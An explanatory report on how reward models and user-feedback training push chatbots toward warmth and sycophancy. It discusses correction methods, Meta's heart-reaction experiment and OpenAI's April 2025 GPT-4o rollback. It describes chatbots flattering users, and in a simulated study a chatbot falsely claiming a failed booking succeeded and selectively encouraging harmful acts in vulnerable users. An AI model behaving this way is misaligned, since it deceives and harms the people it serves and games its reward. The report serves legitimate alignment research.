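Correctness adds 1.0 to the score at a fixed tone (the difference between the rows), and warmth adds 0.4 at fixed correctness (the difference between the columns). The curt correct answer still scores 0.6 more than the warm wrong one, so under the Bradley–Terry rule it should win sigmoid(0.6) = 65% of comparisons, compared with 73% if both answers had the same tone.

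The averages can hide questions on which tone outweighs correctness. Suppose the correctness premium is 1.2 on 80% of the questions and only 0.2 on the hardest 20%. The average is still 1.0, but on the hard questions the warm wrong answer scores 0.2 more than the curt correct one, so training would favour it. The developer should therefore also count the questions on which the warm wrong answer scores higher.

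The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of questions. If the warmth premium has a standard deviation of 2 across questions, 400 questions are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.2.

A language model can write the warm versions, but someone should check that the answers haven't changed. When Isley and colleagues had a model reword Reddit comments more courteously, 97.9% kept the same verdict. At that rate, about 17 of 800 warm versions would have a different answer.

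The closest published experiment varies confidence instead of warmth. *One Bias After Another* tested five public reward models on correct and wrong answers, each stated either directly or after an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". Both correct answers should score above both wrong ones, but the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. A reward model that ranks two direct answers correctly may therefore rank them wrongly when their phrasing differs.

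### Why accuracy on held-out ratings misses the fault

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts ratings held out from its training data. These normally come from the same raters as the training ratings, so they contain the same biases.

Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on held-out ratings can favor one that is biased toward warmth. In the leap-year example, the raters valued correctness at 1.0 and warmth at 1.2. Suppose a biased reward model has the same weights, and an unbiased one gives warmth no weight. The held-out set has 800 pairs in which a correct and a wrong reply share the same tone, and 200 in which a curt correct reply is paired with a warm wrong one. Both models agree with 73% of the ratings in the first group. In the second group, the biased model scores the warm wrong reply higher and agrees with 55% of the ratings, while the unbiased model scores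 the correct reply higher and agrees with 45%. Overall accuracy is therefore 69.5% for the biased model and 67.5% for the unbiased one.

Other shortcuts can raise held-out accuracy in the same way. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. Each comparison was in the training data 20 times and outside it five times. They then looked for features of the replies that correlated with successful predictions. In PRISM, which has replies from 21 chatbots, the strongest predictor was which chatbots had written the two replies. Recognising a popular chatbot's style helps on held-out PRISM ratings but may be useless elsewhere, so they recommend testing on chatbots or groups of users that the training data leaves out.

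Politeness had much less influence than length and complexity. On unseen PRISM comparisons, the average effect on the researchers' scale was 0.05 for politeness and 0.36 for length and complexity. In Community Alignment, the figures were 0.07 and 0.20. Still, the reward models trained on Community Alignment seem to have used politeness as a heuristic. They did better on unseen comparisons when raters had chosen the more polite reply, and this advantage shrank once the comparisons were in the training data.

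The reward models scored replies lower for apologising, perhaps because apologies often introduce refusals. On unseen PRISM comparisons, they were less accurate when the reply raters chose opened with something like an apology. In both datasets, they were also less accurate when the chosen reply opened with appreciation, so they didn't favour every kind of courtesy.

The politeness and apology scores came from automatic classifiers, and the results are correlations. A small average effect doesn't rule out a serious bias, because if the two replies in most pairs are about equally polite, politeness will have little influence on average even if it matters a lot when the replies differ in politeness.

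### Measuring five biases with altered pairs

Altered pairs avoid this problem because the researcher creates the difference between the replies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to measure five biases, with 100 questions for each: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy.

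The researchers made each pair by having a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites and left out the original. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, such as smoothing its prose, and comparing two rewrites helps cancel those changes. The same method would improve the four-version test.

The researchers reported two measures:

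- Skew is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people.

In tests, four reward models trained on the same public collection of comparisons preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs and longer answers in 60.1%. A high skew isn't necessarily a fault. People preferred lists about as often as the models did, so miscalibration was lowest for lists, at 12.6%. It was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% across the five biases tested.

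The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but they often chose it in different pairs, so miscalibration was still 40.6%. Three commercial chatbots acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who asks a chatbot to check ratings for sycophancy may therefore make this bias worse.

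The sycophantic versions mixed agreement with praise and enthusiasm. For example, one answer about exercise began by telling the user they were absolutely right to ask. These results therefore can't distinguish a preference for warmth from one for agreement.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly having more of a feature correlated with a reply being chosen. Averaged over the five biases, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's.

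To see where this came from, the researchers examined 2,500 of the comparisons used in training. When only one reply had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have turned these modest tendencies into strong preferences. But the people who judged the altered pairs were not the raters behind the training data, so some of the gap could reflect different tastes. The researchers also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two replies.

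### Retraining on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then used altered pairs to correct the reward models. They found training comparisons in which neither reply had a given bias and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply. The other reply was still labeled as better, so the new pair trained the reward model to penalize the bias. They trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

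Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5% to 10.0%. The paper reports these drops as 6.9% and 10.6%, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, miscalibration fell by about 18% and the skew gap by about half. Scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, hardly changed.

The benefit was uneven:

| Bias | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
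|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The reward models had not favoured sycophancy or lists more than people did, so penalising these features moved the models further from people's choices, which the researchers call overcorrection. It is less clear whether overcorrecting for sycophancy did any harm. Miscalibration is measured against people's choices, so a reward model that stopped rewarding flattery would score worse wherever people enjoy being flattered.

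For warmth, the method has a more serious problem. It adds the feature only to losing replies, which would teach a reward model that warmth is a sign of a bad answer. The four-version test offers a way round this. A developer can train on two kinds of pair in equal numbers:

- The curt correct answer beats the warm wrong one.
- The warm correct answer beats the curt wrong one.

In a balanced set of pairs, the correct answer always wins and the warm answer wins half the time. Warmth then doesn't help predict the label, so training pushes the reward model's bonus for warmth towards zero. If the warm answer were wrong in every pair, the reward model would fit the labels best by penalising warmth. Balancing the pairs requires questions with known answers, and the correction might not carry over to requests for advice or feedback, which have none.

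### Penalising or removing a direction

Another approach works on the reward model's internal activity. Papadatos and Freedman did this in 2024 with the linear probe described earlier, which learned from replies labelled as sycophantic or not. If R is the original reward and S is the probe's sycophancy score:

new reward = R − λS

To set λ, they had a chatbot write 32 comments on each of a set of poems, without telling it the user's opinion. They chose λ so that the penalty's standard deviation was three-quarters of the original reward's. If the standard deviation were 2 for the reward and 4 for the sycophancy score, λ would be 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375.

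The penalty reduced sycophancy, but S is negative for replies that the probe classifies as independent, so the formula also raises their reward. With λ at 0.375, a reply with an S of −8 gains 3 points. If the probe gave its lowest scores to harsh replies, training would favour harshness. Papadatos and Freedman also warn that probes can be brittle, and a developer needs access to the reward model's internals to use one.

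There is also no correct verdict on a poem, so the experiment couldn't show whether the penalty lowered the reward for agreeing with users who were right. *One Bias After Another* tested this on questions with known answers, using a related method that removes a direction from the reward model's activity instead of subtracting a penalty.

Just before it scores a reply, a reward model represents it as a long list of numbers, h. To find the direction for hedging, the researchers averaged h over hedged answers, averaged it over direct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling the result to a length of 1, they had the direction p. They then replaced h with:

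h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the reply lies along the direction, and α is the strength of the correction. If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), full strength would give (0, 4) and half strength would give (1.5, 4). The reward model then scores the reply using the corrected h.

The correction worked fairly well for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the public test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

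The best correction strength differed between reward models. In one test, the researchers measured how well a reward model's preference for a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label matched whether the model could answer the question. Full-strength correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 in another, which did best at half strength. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero in both. Too strong a correction seems to remove useful information along with the bias.

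The method failed to correct reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user. The test used only questions that a reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored the user's answer 24–63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreement is useful evidence when the user is right, and a single direction doesn't separate those cases from ones where the user is wrong.

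The researchers didn't test warmth, which might be as easy to remove as hedging, since both depend largely on wording. But if warm replies in the training data were also better in other ways, removing warmth could also remove some of the information about quality. The developer can find out by repeating the four-version test afterwards and checking whether the warmth premium shrank while the correctness premium stayed the same.

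### Rewards built from a rubric

A rubric makes the weight on each behaviour visible. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the reward is a sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Each s is a language model's score for one behaviour, such as overstating certainty, and each w is the weight on that behaviour. The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 such items and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Three open models scored sets of replies on these items and ranked the replies according to the constitution. The researchers then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings.

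Sycophancy needed its own test because a reply that agrees with the user may be sincere. The grader compared each reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance had changed. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was close to zero for Qwen and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The researchers could see Gemma's positive weight and replace it with a penalty, whereas in an ordinary reward model the same preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

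They used the new reward to choose the best reply to each prompt from a fixed set, then trained the models on those replies. After this training, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it. This was also true for arguments, although the training had covered only poems and maths solutions. Some dependence remained, partly because of grading errors. If the grader gives the more sycophantic of two replies the lower sycophancy score, the wrong reply will be chosen even with a huge penalty for sycophancy.

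The researchers also tried limiting the signs of the weights, so that desirable behaviours could never lower the reward and undesirable ones could never raise it. This would have ruled out Gemma's positive weight automatically. But the limit allows a weight of zero, so it prevents the reward from favouring sycophancy without guaranteeing that the reward will discourage it.

A rubric can also block a bias if none of its items express it. In another experiment, the researchers added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the stereotypes on to the chatbot, but rubric-based ones mostly didn't. The rubric could score whether a reply treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured. Similarly, if a rubric has no item for warmth, raters' preference for warmth can't directly affect the reward. It could still have an indirect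 effect through items that tend to correlate with warmth, or through a grader that scores pleasant replies too generously.

The developer also can't control behaviours missing from the rubric, and training may exploit them. The experiments only involved choosing from fixed sets of replies, so they don't show how well a rubric works under reinforcement learning, where training can keep finding replies that the grader wrongly scores highly.

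### What each correction requires

The choice between these methods depends largely on what the developer knows in advance.

| Correction | Name of the bias | Examples of it | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on altered pairs | Needed | Needed, but a language model can write them | Needed for the balanced version |
| Probe penalty or direction removal | Needed | Needed, with labels | Not needed, but justified agreement may suffer |
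| Rubric with adjusted weights | Needed | Not needed | Needed only to score facts |
| Separate reward for checked facts | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The first three methods can correct only biases that someone has thought of. A separate reward for verified correctness, based on experts' judgments or software tests, works against any feature that makes wrong answers attractive, even one nobody has thought of. It can't be used for the many prompts that have no answer to check.

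The minimal-change correction by Shapira and colleagues penalises agreement only with false beliefs, so it also needs a source of truth to identify them. Adjusting public votes for position and earlier votes needs only the voting records, but it does not correct for tone.

To correct for warmth, a developer with a few hundred factual questions could start with balanced retraining, using some of the questions to correct the reward model and the rest to test it. A rubric is better suited to feedback and advice because it can score how a reply treats the user even when there is no known correct answer.

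### Coldness and needless disagreement

A correction can easily go too far. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 for correctness and 0.6 for agreeing with the user, and the developer subtracts a penalty from every reply that agrees. The table shows how often a correct reply would beat a wrong one under the Bradley–Terry rule.

| Penalty for agreement | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 83% |
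| 0.6 | 73% | 73% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 45% |

If a developer tests the chatbot only with users who are mistaken, the largest penalty for agreement looks best, but it teaches the chatbot to contradict people who are right. Tests of agreement should therefore include users with correct beliefs.

Something similar has already happened with length. *One Bias After Another* found that several recent reward models, trained on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, penalise length instead. They sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The four-version test would also catch the equivalent for tone, a reward model that scores a curt wrong answer above a warm correct one.

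Coldness can also result from a poor measure of sycophancy. Isley and colleagues examined a common kind of score that counts validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing. Among replies that told people they were in the wrong, this score correlated with courteous engagement at 0.64. Rewording comments more courteously raised their sycophancy scores, even though almost all kept the same verdict. A developer who used such scores to train a probe would penalise polite disagreement.

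That would have a drawback, because participants in the same research expected the person asking for advice to be more likely to listen to the courteous version. Pairs like those in *FIGS*, where the replies share a warm opening and differ only in their conclusion, are better examples for a probe because courtesy can't distinguish them.

Isley and colleagues also found that just telling a chatbot to be more receptive could make it side with users more often. When they anchored it to its own independent judgment first, it became much more courteous without becoming more deferential. A developer could use this method to write warm replies for training.

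The warmth premium therefore needn't be reduced to zero. A small premium encourages the chatbot to phrase correct answers kindly, as long as warm wrong answers still score below curt correct ones. A rubric can penalise overly harsh and overly soft feedback as separate items, as *From Constitutions to Control* does.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token in a reply. The replies became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

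A penalty on warmth could have a similar effect. If a chatbot can no longer raise its score by being friendly, training may push it towards confident wording or agreement instead.

Testing a reward model on a fixed set of replies can't establish that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that removes a bias, one that shifts it and one that overcorrects can all produce identical scores on the set, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in it. The trained chatbot may write kinds of reply that the set barely contains, and its behaviour depends on how the reward model scores those. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted.

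The four-version test also uses prepared replies, so it has the same limit. Although it can reveal a fault in a reward model, it can't establish that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different chatbots, through either best-of-N or further training, and examining the resulting replies. For tone, the developer would compare replies chosen under the old and new rewards on correctness, warmth, harshness, confidence, length and agreement with the user. If the new replies are less warm but more confident and less correct, the correction has replaced a bias toward warmth with a bias toward confidence.

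## Training a deployed chatbot on its users' reactions

Testing a reward model on prepared replies can reveal a fault in it, but a developer can learn how the reward changes a chatbot's behavior only by training one and letting people use it. Meta and OpenAI have both done this with reactions from the public. Meta varied a single reward and published the results, while OpenAI changed several things at once and had to withdraw the new model within days.

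### Meta's experiment with hearts

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. Each example contained a reply, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled replies with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. A reply that pleased the user but got no heart was still labeled 0, so the model, like Meta's thumbs model, learned to predict whether users would leave a heart rather than whether they were pleased.

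The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward based on expert annotators' comparisons, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the base policy. The researchers then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to the three versions. Each version received at least a million prompts.

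| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Length of replies | Baseline | +1% | −2% |

Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions.

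At the baseline rate, a million prompts receive about 1,000 hearts, so the two gains are roughly 100 and 280 more hearts per million prompts. The 95% range is 1–19% for the smaller gain and 19–37% for the larger one. These ranges were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send dozens of prompts, and some people give hearts far more readily than others. The true ranges are therefore probably wider, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

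Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 0.25 means the version with no heart reward would win about 56% of helpfulness comparisons against the version with the largest heart reward. It would win 52% against the middle version.

### Mostly a change of tone

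Reply length often confounds results like these, as it does on the public leaderboards. Here it barely changed, partly because the researchers had made sure that the heart model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). Longer replies therefore can't explain the larger gain in hearts. The three versions also shared a base policy, a training method and two of their rewards, so the larger gain almost certainly came from the heart reward.

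A sentiment classifier rated replies from the model trained on heart reactions as more positive. The researchers read samples and found them more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The experiment doesn't isolate tone completely, because the chatbot also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so the reward model gave high scores to farewells. In one sample, the reply it scored highest after a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The most heavily trained version of the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear.

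The word "bye" accounts for little of the gain. Replies containing it were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so raising their share by about 2 percentage points should increase hearts by only about 2%. The loss of follow-up questions may matter more to users, since a chatbot that doesn't ask has to guess what they meant.

The way the researchers combined the rewards may have favored farewells. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and the prompts for the heart reward came from ordinary use. If the researchers ranked replies to those prompts by heart score alone, a farewell could come first without being useful.

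The main thing Han and colleagues did not report is how often each version got facts wrong. The heart model, as noted earlier, was poor at judging factuality, and users give hearts to factual answers they believe are correct, whether or not they are. The 28% rise in hearts could therefore have come with more errors, fewer errors or the same number.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI builds each update to a ChatGPT model by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added the thumbs reward and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI later wrote that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

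A new reward can do this even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 1.5 higher. If the primary reward has 70% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 30%, the honest reply leads by 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25. At 50% each, the flattering reply leads by 0.25. These weights are invented because OpenAI has not published its reward weights.

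OpenAI's checks before launch gave conflicting results. Its offline tests, which score replies to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could settle the matter, and it decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

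*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a sharper account of the disagreement, based on a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the winning candidate HH. Users in the A/B test preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH validated users with over-the-top language and was too eager to keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. The two accounts may describe the same complaint, since a tone that validates everything is hard to separate from sycophancy.

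OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and users complained almost immediately. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

### Were the thumbs to blame?

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the incident, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second post, it gave a more cautious "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also wrote that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

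The company could settle the question with an ablation, retraining the same model without the thumbs reward and changing nothing else. Meta's comparison was close to an ablation, but OpenAI has not published one for this update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI concluded that the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. This is stronger evidence than the posts alone, but their report does not describe how the teams ruled out the other changes.

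The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. The company kept it to avoid losing its gains in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. User feedback could still have contributed, since OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as one of the ways it teaches its models in general.

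It is easier to establish that the release process failed than what caused the sycophancy. The model did well in offline tests, users preferred it, and they returned daily at a higher rate, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Simulated users and targeted harm

Before the GPT-4o incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested how far training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could go wrong. The researchers started with a small Llama chatbot that its developer had already trained for safety. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle.

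In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as though nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. They rated it well if it supported them, and within a few cycles it encouraged them.

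Most real users wouldn't reward that, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, who were described in their backgrounds as easily led, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This happened even when the chatbot wasn't told outright that a user was gullible.

Harm of this kind barely changes an average. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot gives harmful replies to 80% of them, a random sample of 1,000 replies will contain about 16 harmful ones. A standard test whose prompts don't mention any vulnerability may contain none. In the researchers' tests, scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little even when all the users rewarded bad behaviour, and didn't change when only 2% did.

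The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was worse at catching.

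The researchers simulated all the users in these experiments and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. The conversations were only one or two turns long. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters have one advantage, because a chatbot usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its reply. It can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A user's messages, or a memory of past chats, could reveal much more.

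### How real users rated risky conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers looked for related patterns in about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify the conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments with Claude's, or lead them to act against their values.

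According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild potential for each kind of distortion appeared in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Users had usually asked for the answers Claude gave them, such as who was right in a quarrel or what to text a partner.

In the thumbs ratings described earlier, users tended to approve of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This held for all three kinds of distortion and was consistent across topics. Ratings fell when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, or had adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but not when they had adopted a false belief.

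OpenAI's first post announced a plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but later ratings miss errors that people never discover. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still expressed those beliefs, even after cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships because of them.

The drop in ratings after regret is partly a result of how the classifier identified these cases. It often relied on users telling Claude that they regretted what they had done, and users who write that are likely to press thumbs down as well. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

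A further experiment suggests that a reward model needn't inherit all of this bias. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and chose the best answers using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much, whereas raw thumbs ratings would have suggested a rise. However, the grader was noisy and may have hidden a modest effect.

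### Why thumbs can't check a model trained on thumbs

An A/B test scored by thumbs has the same biases as the reward. The approval rates from the leap-year example (curt wrong 50%, curt correct 73%, warm wrong 77%, warm correct 90%) show how this can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose that training on thumbs makes a chatbot warmer but less accurate, and that tone and correctness are unrelated within each version:

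| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warm replies | 20% | 60% |
| Correct replies | 70% | 60% |
| Thumbs-up | 70% | 76% |

The A/B test would report a clear improvement, and testing more users would only make the company surer of it.

Such a test can still reveal one kind of over-optimization, in which the reward model's score rises but real users don't respond. Han and colleagues compared their heart model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot with the change in hearts that each version brought, and found a correlation of 0.95. The heart model was therefore good at predicting hearts, but the comparison didn't test whether correct answers get more hearts.

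Counting how many people come back isn't an independent check either, since HH also did well on daily return.

### Reasons to keep user feedback

The reactions are still worth keeping. Expert annotators follow a company's guidelines, which Han and colleagues argue miss some of real users' goals and circumstances. Reactions also arrive continuously, cost almost nothing to collect, and cover the prompts that people actually send.

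Some evidence suggests that reactions reflect more than a passing mood. Han and colleagues examined whether people were still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after their first active day. For every 10 percentage points more hearts on the first day, the odds that a person was still active were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may be more inclined both to give hearts and to stay.

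We also can't infer much from the link about the value of training on hearts. If the first-day figure is hearts per reply, a 28% rise from 0.1% is 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that rise would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The paper gives no retention figures for the three versions and lists retention among the signals to explore next.

User feedback also helped end the GPT-4o incident. The A/B test had averaged users' reactions, and the averages favoured HH. After the launch, users wrote out what was wrong with it, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI acted within two days.

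### Reward, ranking aid or alarm

The safest use of reactions is to flag conversations for review. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer can have staff read a sample of the conversations that received one. Selection bias matters less here because the aim is to find faults, not to estimate how common they are. But flattery and false beliefs attract thumbs-up, so staff should also read well-rated conversations, especially about relationships and health, where Anthropic found some of the highest rates of disempowerment potential.

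Ranking replies with a thumbs model is much safer when the company does it once, to choose which reply to show, than when it repeatedly trains the chatbot on the winners. Meta later limited its thumbs model to ranking candidate replies for its chat characters, which keeps the choice within what the chatbot already writes. The heart experiment gives reason not to rely on that limit, because it also chose the best of four replies, over about 10,000 training steps. Suppose a gushing style appears in 1% of replies and always wins. If the chatbot learns to write like the winners, the style appears in 4% of replies after one full round of best-of-four, 15% after two and 47% after three. A drift penalty slows this increase.

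If a company uses reactions as a reward, it can count them only for replies that meet a quality threshold, as Han and colleagues suggest. Suppose a full answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0 for hearts, while a cheerful farewell scores 0.6 and 2.5. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on hearts, the full answer wins 1.05 to 0.67, but raising the weight on hearts to 0.3 makes the farewell win 1.17 to 1.05. If hearts count only for replies that score at least 1.2 for helpfulness, the farewell gets 0.42 and loses at either weight. This method depends on the helpfulness score being reliable. To protect accuracy, a developer would need to set a similar minimum for correctness on prompts with checkable answers.

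No weight is safe in every case, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores and on how hard the company optimizes. Han and colleagues limited over-optimization by training versions with different weights and comparing them. They judged that a weight of 0.1 gave a healthy balance and saw no exploitation of the reward there. But that version already produced "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and about half as many follow-up questions. A cautious developer would start at zero and accept a higher weight only if it passed the checks below, which might rule out even 0.1.

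OpenAI has not said that it stopped using reactions. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, instead of looking only at whether people liked an answer in the moment. It gave no details of the change, and it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. When it launched GPT-5 that month, it used users' preferences, their switches between models and measured correctness to train the part of the system that chooses between models.

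### Checks that can stop a release

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as sycophancy or unreliability, even when the A/B results look good and the evidence is a tester's judgment. This commitment would have given the testers' doubts about HH more weight. Someone must still decide how much doubt is enough to block a launch, so measures with limits set in advance are useful too.

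OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a better A/B test for sycophancy, in which the company measured it in a random sample of replies to real users instead of relying on their ratings. GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users than the most recent GPT-4o. On a fixed set of prompts, it had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o.

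OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results, the model may have learned to satisfy that grader. Using thumbs feedback to test a model trained on thumbs feedback has the same weakness. A company can avoid this problem by testing with a grader that played no part in training and having people check a sample of its decisions.

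To measure correctness, OpenAI had a language model with web access look for factual errors in replies to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The grading model's verdicts matched people's 75% of the time, and when they differed, the model had often found a real error. By this measure, GPT-5's main model gave 44% fewer replies with a major factual error than GPT-4o did. The same test could compare a chatbot trained on reactions with an otherwise identical one that wasn't, a comparison missing from Meta's experiment.

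This check needs far less data than counting reactions. A company would have to grade about 3,800 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in major errors from 10% to 12% of replies. To have the same chance of detecting a 9.7% relative rise in hearts from a base of 0.1% of replies, it would need about 1.7 million replies from each version.

Averages can hide harms that affect few users. The simulated experiments are a reason to test the chatbot on conversations like those it was trained on, adding details that mark some users as vulnerable, and to report those users' results separately. Simple counts of behaviour, such as how often replies end with a question or a farewell, are also worth tracking, because they would have revealed the side effects of Meta's heart reward even at the smaller weight.

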